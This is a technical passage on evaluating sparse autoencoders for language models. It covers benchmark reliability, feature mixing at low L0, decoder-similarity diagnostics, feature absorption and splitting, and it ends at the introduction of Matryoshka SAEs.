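Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One check compared an intact Gemma Scope SAE with two damaged copies. The first copy had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent fired at the right time but contributed the wrong direction. The second had random weights and the same L0 as the original. The scores come from a reduced version of the benchmark, so they are comparable only with each other.

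| Measure | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Both kinds of probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder would not change their scores. It would ruin the reconstruction and therefore lower FVE. However, FVE does not depend on which latents produced the reconstruction, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

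Random weights lower every score, but probing still reaches about 0.74, and automated interpretability is close to the 71% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. RAVEL falls well below 0.5 for both damaged SAEs, probably because SAEBench puts the reconstruction into the model without adding back what the SAE missed. A bad reconstruction can then make the model's answers wrong by itself, so RAVEL partly measures fidelity. For SCR and TPP, SAEBench adds the missing part back.

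### How much scores vary by chance

All these measures involve random choices, such as which latents or texts to sample. Chanin ran each measure five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents and takes its input from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Because the SAE never changed, any variation in the scores is noise. The table gives the standard deviation of each measure's scores as a percentage of their mean, and the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher could trust after running the measure once on each.

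| Measure | Mean score | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

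The difference between two runs must exceed 3.93 times the standard deviation of a single run to be significant at the 5% level. The difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, and it must exceed 2.78 of its own standard deviations because Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate the variation. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, two SAEs would have to differ by nearly the whole average score. The standard deviation of that score is 23% of its mean, partly because the mean is close to zero. RAVEL's cause score has nearly the same standard deviation (0.019, against 0.021 for TPP), but this is only 2.8% of its mean.

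RAVEL's final score varies by only 0.2%, although it is the average of a cause score and an isolation score that each vary by more than 2%. If the errors in these two scores were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value is 0.001, so the errors must almost cancel out. This is probably because training optimizes the mask for both goals at once, and different seeds reach different compromises between changing the country and preserving the language. The average is stable, but it gives little information about which of the two an SAE does better.

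Chanin found a similar pattern on another Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, where RAVEL was not available. The noise in automated interpretability, sae-probes and sparse probing at k = 5 is small enough that a single run can detect moderate differences, but low noise does not show that they measure the right thing.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also expects a good measure to improve as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. A Matryoshka SAE learns a nested dictionary, in which smaller portions must also reconstruct the activation alone. Squared error, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score improved with training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were deleted. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even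 with 10 latents deleted, the setting Chanin treats as standard. The SCR declines were at rates equivalent to total drops of about 0.09 and 0.05 over the run.

By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that scores rose on average as TopK and ReLU SAEs were trained. Chanin concludes that SCR and TPP must be flawed because they would favour a less trained SAE, but this assumes that training improves the latents. If sparse reconstruction conflicts with keeping concepts separate, an accurate measure of separation should fall during training. Karvonen and colleagues also noted that feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over, increases with training time. Falling scores alone therefore don't show whether the measure is flawed or the SAE is getting worse.

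Chanin tested the benchmarks on synthetic data. The activations are sums of known directions, so Chanin could measure how closely an SAE's dictionary matched them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and compared their ranking on each benchmark with their ranking by true match. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 at k = 16 for concepts that involved features the SAEs had room to learn. On the simplest tasks, however, almost every SAE scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation for TPP was about zero with 10 latents deleted and 0.60 with 500 deleted. With 500 deleted, it was even higher (0.71) in a control test on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, so TPP was probably measuring something other than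 a good match.

SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted and −0.64 with 500. Better dictionaries scored worse at 500, so the measure itself is probably at fault when it deletes many latents. The evidence against SCR is weaker at 10 latents, because 0.65 is comparable to the results for sparse probing. But SCR also ranked an artificial SAE made from the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features fired, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each figure comes from only five SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

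Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been tested this way, because synthetic activations have no text for a judge to read and no language model whose answers could change. Confidence in these measures therefore rests on human comparisons and plausibility.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

New SAE designs usually differ from old ones in small ways, so a useful measure has to detect small differences. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. The versions differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used. For each of 34 scores, Chanin then divided the variation into the parts due to the version, the starting point, and fluctuation between checkpoints. If a score were pure noise, the version would account for more than 20% of its variation less than once in 1,000 times, so Chanin took 20% as the threshold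 for a reliable signal.

Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Three of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and one is the share of latents that ever fire. Of the 28 measures of feature quality, only three passed: sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL's final score. The table also gives results for the four more varied SAEs from the training experiment. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between SAEs with the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same SAE.

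| Measure | Signal-to-noise, varied SAEs | Variation due to version, similar SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.2 | 39% |
| FVE | 14.2 | 39% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 | 16% |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 | 27% (k = 1), 25% (k = 5) |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 | 5% |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | 25% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 16% |

No measure of feature quality separated the SAEs as cleanly as squared error. For the varied SAEs, the rankings from different measures tended to agree, with an average correlation of 0.44. For the similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, and the rankings from sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 tended to be opposite. The experiment is small, and the checkpoint variation includes some real improvement from training, so the exact percentages matter less than their order.

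Squared error has advantages unrelated to its relevance. It averages over every entry of every activation, it requires no labels, classifiers or language-model judge, and SAEs are trained to reduce it. A researcher who makes a small change to an SAE can therefore tell more reliably whether fidelity improved than whether the latents did. This gives even someone who cares only about interpretability a practical reason to choose the version with the better FVE.

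That choice could be wrong. Among the similar SAEs, the version with the fewest nested portions had the best squared error and FVE from all three starting points. A different version had the best sae-probes score at k = 5, also from all three. With four versions, the same one would come out best from all three starting points by chance one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that choosing by fidelity gave the worse SAE. But it shows how a choice based on a steady measure can conflict with the result of a more relevant one.

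A finding that two designs are equally interpretable may also be due to noise, since unequal designs will often look the same on a measure that can't detect a difference of the relevant size. Rerunning the benchmark on the same SAEs reduces only the benchmark's own noise. For sparse probing at k = 1, 71% of the variation came from the SAE's random starting point and only 5% from its version, so a fair comparison requires training each design several times. Each training run in Chanin's experiment was relatively short, at about three hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre chip.

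## How too few active latents make mixed features reconstruct better

Like noise, having too few active latents can make a fidelity ranking misleading. When an activation contains more features than the SAE has active latents, blending features can reconstruct the activation better than giving each feature its own latent. Researchers call this feature mixing, or feature hedging when limited capacity is the cause.

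### An example with two features

Suppose a model has two features whose directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are perpendicular unit vectors. Both are present on 20% of tokens, each is present alone on another 20%, and neither is present on the remaining 40%. An SAE has two latents but may activate only one per token. It activates the latent whose direction best matches the activation, sets that latent's value by projecting the activation onto the direction, and adds no constant vector.

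The correct dictionary has one latent along each feature. It makes no error when a single feature is present. When both are present, it reproduces one and omits the other, for a squared error of 1. Its expected error is therefore 0.2.

Now tilt each latent toward the other feature by an angle θ. A feature that occurs alone no longer lies exactly along its latent, and the error is sin²θ. When both features are present, the activation has a squared length of 2, of which the active latent captures (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 + sin 2θ. That leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ. If $p$ is the probability that both are present and $q$ the probability of each one alone, the expected error is

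$$E(\theta) = p\,(1-\sin 2\theta) + 2q\,\sin^2\theta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2θ = p/q. Here $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the best tilt is 22.5°. At this tilt, the error on tokens with both features falls from 1 to 0.29, and the error on tokens with one feature rises from 0 to 0.15. The expected error falls from 0.200 to about 0.117. Each feature is present on 40% of tokens and so has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which makes the total variance 0.48. The tilt therefore raises FVE from about 58% to about 76%.

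The slope of $E$ at θ = 0 is −2p, so in this simple case a small tilt reduces the error if the two features ever occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. If they were independent, with each still present on 40% of tokens, a tilt of about 17° would reduce the error from 0.160 to 0.112.

When a feature occurs alone, the same latent fires as before, so a score that depends only on when latents fire might not detect the change. Someone editing the model would notice it, because raising the first latent by one unit now adds 0.92 of $f_1$ and 0.38 of $f_2$, and changing either latent alone changes both features.

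### The same effect in trained SAEs

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial activations made from perpendicular features. Because they generated the data, they knew its true L0, the average number of features present per activation.

Their small model had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. The researchers started a second SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature but none of one another's. When the correlation was negative, they mixed in a negative amount of the first feature. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger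 and as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a latent for French poetry that also subtracts a little of the Harry Potter feature. Adding such a latent to a model's activations might push them in a direction that corresponds to no concept. The researchers suspect this is one reason that steering models with latents has given disappointing results.

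The larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The most common feature was present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11. An SAE with 50 latents again learned every feature when its L0 was also 11. When its L0 was 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

The researchers then limited the correct dictionary to five active latents as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE had the wrong dictionary but 44% less error, and therefore a higher FVE, since both were reconstructing the same data. The trained SAEs beat the correct dictionary whenever L0 was below 11, so a researcher relying on a sparsity-fidelity curve would reject a training method that found exactly the right features.

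Both assumptions behind the curve fail in this model. At equal L0, SAEs that reconstruct better have worse latents, and lowering L0 changes which directions the SAE learns as well as how many it uses.

### What the theorems prove, and where correlation comes in

*Sparse but Wrong* includes two theorems about this. One covers essentially the example above, with two features and one active latent, and concludes that the dictionary with the lowest expected error is a mixed one. The other covers TopK SAEs and any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but left out. Tilting latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$ changes the expected error at the rate

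$$-2\,P\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the probability of this situation and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features when it occurs. The rate is always negative, so gradient training will leave the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The theorem gives the direction of the first step only. How far the mixing goes depends on the data.

The formula also doesn't quite match the experiments. Feature strengths are positive, so it predicts a tilt toward any feature that is sometimes left out, whatever the correlation. In the five-feature model, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. A remark in the paper attributes the sign to correlation, but this does not follow from the formula, because the product of two positive strengths cannot be negative.

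The discrepancy is probably due mostly to the decoder's constant vector, which the trained SAEs have but the theorems leave out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. Suppose the latent tracks $f_1$ and fires with a value of 1 whenever $f_1$ is present. Along $f_2$, the SAE then outputs a constant $c$ when the latent is silent and $c + s$ when it fires, where $s$ is the amount of $f_2$ mixed into the latent. Squared error is smallest when each output equals the average amount of $f_2$ in that case. If $f_2$ always has a strength of 1, the best $s$ is how often $f_2$ occurs when $f_1$ is present minus how often it occurs when $f_1$ is absent. The table compares this prediction with what the SAEs learned.

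| Relation between the features | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ is | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ is not | Predicted $s$ | Mixing in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None |
| $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$ | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

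In the independent case, the SAE's constant vector contained $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, as this reasoning predicts. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positively correlated features, where a mixed latent also fires on some inputs that contain $f_2$ alone, which increases the penalty. In the hierarchical and negatively correlated cases, mixing does not make the latent fire more often, so a sparsity penalty does not discourage it.

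With a constant vector, then, mixing occurs only when the features are correlated. In real models, nearly every pair of concepts is likely to have some correlation, positive or negative, so this condition rules out little mixing.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

In *Feature Hedging*, the SAE mixed correlated features because its dictionary had too few latents. When the researchers added a second latent, the SAE learned both features exactly. Language models presumably have more features than any SAE has latents, so the researchers expected some of this mixing in every language model SAE and designed a test for it.

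Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on a real model, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also trained an unmodified copy on the same extra data. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted what they would expect along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the result was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent whose decoder moved most along the new direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

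L0 mattered much less than width by this measure. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 showed somewhat more mixing. The test detects only mixing that adding latents reduces, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *Sparse but Wrong*. If two features already have latents but the L0 is too low for the SAE to activate both, adding latents at the same L0 won't reduce their mixing.

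A larger experiment on artificial data shows the same conflict between reconstruction fidelity and latent quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations generated from 16,384 features. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became slightly less accurate at detecting the features they matched best.

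Mixing features within latents may have only a limited effect on which latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested in toy models whether the latents that fire for single features still fire when those features occur together. Some did not, and the paper suggests hedging as a plausible reason, since a negative component of one feature can push another feature's latent below zero. But the deviations were mild, even with 100 features and fewer latents than features.

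### When too many latents are active

A high L0 causes a different failure. In the two-feature example, 40% of tokens contain one feature and 20% contain both, so the true L0 is 0.8. Suppose the SAE can now activate both latents on the same token, and each latent is tilted 10° *away* from the other feature. Positive amounts of the two tilted latents can still add up to $f_1$, to $f_2$ or to their sum, so the reconstruction is perfect. This SAE uses two latents on every token that contains either feature, for an L0 of 1.2. At that L0, the tilted latents and the correct dictionary both have zero reconstruction error, so we can't use reconstruction loss to tell them apart.

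The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares the effects of setting L0 too low and too high in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. One feature was positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE blended this feature into all the other latents and gave it no latent of its own. At an L0 of 3, the blending was stronger, and the latents for the ten or so most common features no longer resembled them. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but the errors had no systematic pattern. The post's explanation is that a high L0 allows several ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, and training may settle on any of them. Setting L0 too high affected rare features most, while setting it too low affected common ones most.

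In the 50-feature model, setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low. The true L0 was 11, and many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but none were at 5.

### Why a low start is hard to undo

In another experiment on the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso steadily lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 while training one SAE, and raised it from 2 to 11 while training another. Each change took 25,000 steps, and training continued at 11 for another 5,000. The first SAE learned the correct features, but the second ended with many wrong ones.

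The researchers' explanation is that a low L0 rewards mixed latents, so training pushes the SAE into an arrangement that is hard to leave by small steps. A high L0 doesn't push it as strongly toward any particular wrong arrangement. The SAE that started low had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so it might have recovered with more training. Still, the experiment suggests that it is better to start with too many active latents and reduce the number.

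The blog post tests a way to avoid having to know the right number of active latents. An SAE was trained on the data whose true L0 was 5 to minimize the sum of two reconstruction errors, one computed with 4 active latents and the other with 8. Some mixing remained when the two errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the error at 8 had 20 times as much weight. Apparently the error at 4 ruled out the arbitrary solutions, and the error at 8 removed the advantage of mixing features.

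### Detecting mixing without knowing the features

To detect mixing in real SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of it in the dictionary itself. If many latents each contain some of the same feature, their directions will resemble each other more than they should. The measure, which the paper calls $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

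$$c_{\text{dec}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\,\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

In the two-feature example, the correct dictionary scores 0. The dictionary that mixes the features because L0 is too low scores sin 45°, or 0.71. The one tilted 10° outward because L0 is too high scores sin 20°, or 0.34. The measure responds to both failures and requires no labels, text or language-model judge. In a larger dictionary, the effect on each pair is weaker. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature and are otherwise perpendicular have a similarity of 0.09.

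In the 50-feature model, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This held for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and it held approximately when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs also tended to settle at an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

A low score indicates correct latents only if the true features are nearly perpendicular or overlap at random. A model may well represent related concepts, such as cats and dogs, with directions that share a component. The latents of a correct dictionary would then be somewhat similar to each other, and minimising the score could favour a different dictionary.

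### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They compared decoder similarity with sparse probing on over 100 labelled tasks. In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing results were best at L0 just above that point.

For Llama, the similarity curve had a clear minimum, much as in the toy models. In layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum was somewhere along a long, nearly flat stretch. In layer 12, it was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The two designs behaved alike at low L0, but JumpReLU SAEs did much better on probing when L0 was high.

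The researchers conclude that L0 should be around 200 to 250 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most public SAEs for which they found a reported L0 have an L0 below 100. If this estimate is right, the best L0 is at or above the top of the 20 to 200 range usually considered reasonable, and much published work has used SAEs that mix features.

The sharp rise in decoder similarity is stronger evidence of mixing than the worse probing at low L0. Mixing would make probing worse, but so would having too few active latents, even in an SAE with perfect directions. The SAE would have to leave out weaker features, and probes that rely on its latents would miss them. Merely omitting features would leave the decoder directions unchanged, so it wouldn't explain the rise in similarity. However, this rise was measured in a few layers of two small models, and the researchers inferred its meaning from toy models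 in which every feature is a single direction.

They are also cautious about using the measure to choose an L0. Because some of the minima are broad, they consider it better at ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, than at finding the best one. It doesn't always agree with probing, particularly at high L0. They recommend using it with other evaluations where these exist, and think it is most useful in fields such as biology, where a model may have no labelled probing tasks. Using decoder similarity to adjust L0 automatically during training worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

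### Whether a real model has one correct L0

In the toy models, a correct L0 exists by construction, because there are finitely many features, each one is either present or absent, and the dictionary has enough latents to represent them all. None of these conditions clearly holds for a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature toy model. The SAEs that mixed features least had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present, rather than 11. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the dictionary was too narrow. The best L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as the model, and a wider SAE should generally need a higher L0.

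A single average L0 may also not suit every latent. To examine this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers projected activations onto the decoder directions. A latent that blends many features should overlap a little, positively or negatively, with most activations, so more mixing should spread these projections more widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate hump of large projections appeared. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner than at 200 while others had become more mixed, so 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs may be less affected by a high L0 because each latent has its own threshold.

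It may not be clear how many features are present. A reader of the blog post asked what the goal should be if a model has almost endlessly many features of diminishing importance. The reply addressed this as a question about width and included the hope that only a few features would be active on any given input. But if a token activates a few features strongly and many others more and more weakly, the number present depends on the minimum activation that counts, which no experiment has settled so far.

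The best L0 also depends on what the SAE is used for. In SynthSAEBench, raising L0 made latents fire on more of their features' occurrences, but also fire more often when the features were absent. Someone searching for every mention of a dangerous topic would accept more false alarms than someone who wants each firing to be reliable. In SAEBench, too, different tasks have different best values of L0.

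We can therefore identify bad values of L0 more confidently than a single good one. An L0 of 10 in the middle of Gemma 2 2B is very probably too low, and 2,000 too high for a BatchTopK SAE. Between about 100 and several hundred, whether a value is good depends on the design, the width, the layer and the task. The problem of too low an L0 still matters for comparisons between designs, which often use values well below 200. At an L0 of 50, a design may have the higher FVE because it has found better directions or because it mixes features more effectively, and the sparsity-fidelity curve looks the same in both cases.

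## How sparsity leaves gaps in general latents

Mixing happens when an SAE has too few latents, or is allowed to activate too few, to reconstruct every feature separately. The pressure for sparsity can cause a different problem when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". This problem can appear even in an SAE that has a latent for every feature and reconstructs perfectly.

Suppose a quarter of the tokens about animals are about dogs, and the model represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. One dictionary has a latent for each direction. Both latents fire on dogs and only the "animal" latent fires on other animals, so an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 latents fire per animal token. Another dictionary has a latent for the "animal" direction that fires on every animal except dogs, and a latent for the sum of the two directions that fires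 on dogs. Exactly 1 latent then fires per animal token. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so they have the same FVE. The second has a lower L0 and therefore ranks higher on the sparsity-fidelity curve, even though its "animal" latent misses the 25% of animal tokens that are about dogs.

Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent incorporates the general direction. It is easy to overlook because every passage on which the general latent fires contains an animal, so someone who reads those passages will conclude that the latent stands for animals. But a search that relies on this latent will miss the dogs, and deleting it will not remove the model's information that a dog is an animal.

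### Why training leads to absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. In their proof, a number δ measures the degree of absorption. On a dog, the "animal" latent has a value of 1 − δ, and the "dog" latent's direction contains δ of the "animal" direction. The two contributions always add up to the correct activation, so the reconstruction error is zero for every δ. The penalty depends on the sum of the latent values, which per animal token is

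$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25\,(2-\delta) = 1.25 - 0.25\,\delta$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training can move toward full absorption in small steps. The proof allows the combined direction to grow longer than one. Most SAEs fix the length at one, so the "dog" latent needs a larger value on dogs. Absorption still lowers the penalty in that case, but the sum falls only to about 1.10.

The researchers saw the same thing in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. A weaker effect, which the researchers call partial absorption, appeared when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. The general latent's value was then 0.67 on inputs with both features,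 compared with 1.00 on inputs with the general feature alone.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees an active latent that they can use for something else. Chanin's team found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features with an L0 of 2. Given how often these features occurred, giving each one its own latent would require an average of 2.14 active latents per input, which is over the limit, while full absorption would require only 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a BatchTopK SAE would absorb features if it had enough active latents for all of them.

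Absorption and mixing respond differently to the SAE's width. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues compare absorption with the mixing that occurs when a dictionary is too narrow:

| | Mixing in a narrow dictionary | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One implies the other |
| Latents available | Only one of the features has its own | Both features have one |
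| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less mixing | More absorption |
| Where it appears | Encoder and decoder of the same latent | Encoder of the general latent, decoder of the specific one |

Making the dictionary wider or narrower therefore reduces one problem at the cost of the other.

### Finding the gaps in a language model

*A is for Absorption* looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because it needed a general concept with instances that are easy to list. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" and "starts with S" form a hierarchy like "dog" and "animal". Gemma 2 2B can name a word's first letter if the prompt contains a few examples. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the full activation, and looked for the latent most closely aligned with the probe.

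One SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but deleting it after removing its S component had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from this latent's component along the S direction.

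Chanin and colleagues then automated the search. For each letter, they identified one or more main latents. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents, and estimated how much deleting each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect also pointed at least slightly along the probe direction and had a much larger effect than the next latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

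They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 penalties and TopK. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. It varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. As L0 increased, the letter latents went from missing many words to missing few, but they also began to fire on many wrong ones. The researchers concluded that adjusting the width and L0 would not be enough to solve absorption.

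These rates probably underestimate absorption, because the method doesn't count words on which the main latent still fires weakly or words where several latents together represent the letter. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By that point the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so deleting latents at the word itself has little effect.

SAEBench uses an extended version that avoids these limits. Instead of deleting latents, it measures how much of the probe direction each one adds to the reconstruction:

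$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{P_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

$P_{\text{main}}$ is the contribution of the letter's main latents, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the contribution of the other latents that point along the probe direction. If the main latent contributes 2 on some word and the others contribute 6, the score is 0.75. Under the original method, this word would not have counted as absorption because the main latent still fires. A word scores zero if the main latents supply all of the letter direction in the activation. SAEBench averages the score over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

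The extended score is more sensitive but less strict. In SAEBench's default settings, any latent with a positive contribution can count as absorbing, so some of the score may come from accidental overlap between directions. Such overlap should increase with L0 because more latents are active, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so accidental overlap is unlikely to explain that trend.

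### One concept spread over many latents

Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, while feature splitting replaces it with several specific latents in a wider SAE. One Gemma Scope SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" but no single latent for words starting with L. *A is for Absorption* detects splitting by training classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. An extra latent counts as part of the same concept if it raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and later ones less than 0.01 each.

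Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to recognise and some users may want to distinguish the two cases. It is more of a problem when a concept is spread over so many latents that they are hard to collect.

A wider SAE can improve its FVE by splitting concepts in this way. Suppose all punctuation marks share a direction with a strength of 1, and commas, full stops and question marks each add their own perpendicular component with a strength of 0.5. If the three are equally common and a single latent represents them all, the error is lowest when it outputs their average. This leaves a squared error of about 0.17 on each mark, or 13% of the activation's squared length. With a separate latent for each mark, the error is zero. Only one latent fires per mark in either case, so FVE rises at the same L0. However, no latent then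 represents punctuation in general, and even the best single latent for detecting it fires on only a third of the marks. Keeping a general latent as well would fix this, but two latents would then fire per mark.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) follows one concept through SAEs of increasing width, all for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Leask and others that when an SAE's width doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

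Features that don't imply each other can also end up in shared latents. An SAE could describe ten colours and ten shapes with 20 latents, two of which fire on each coloured shape. With 100 latents, it could give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent, so that only one fires. Researchers call this feature composition. The sparser code has no latent for red, even if the model treats colour and shape independently.

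Karvonen and colleagues found the same conflict in SAEBench when they increased the width of their SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design. The rise in automated interpretability isn't surprising, because a latent for commas is at least as easy to describe as one for punctuation. Automated interpretability scores each latent separately, so it doesn't show when a general concept no longer has its own latent.

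### Matryoshka SAEs

The main response to absorption and splitting has been the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It has one dictionary, but the loss requires several portions of it, each containing the last, to reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i$$

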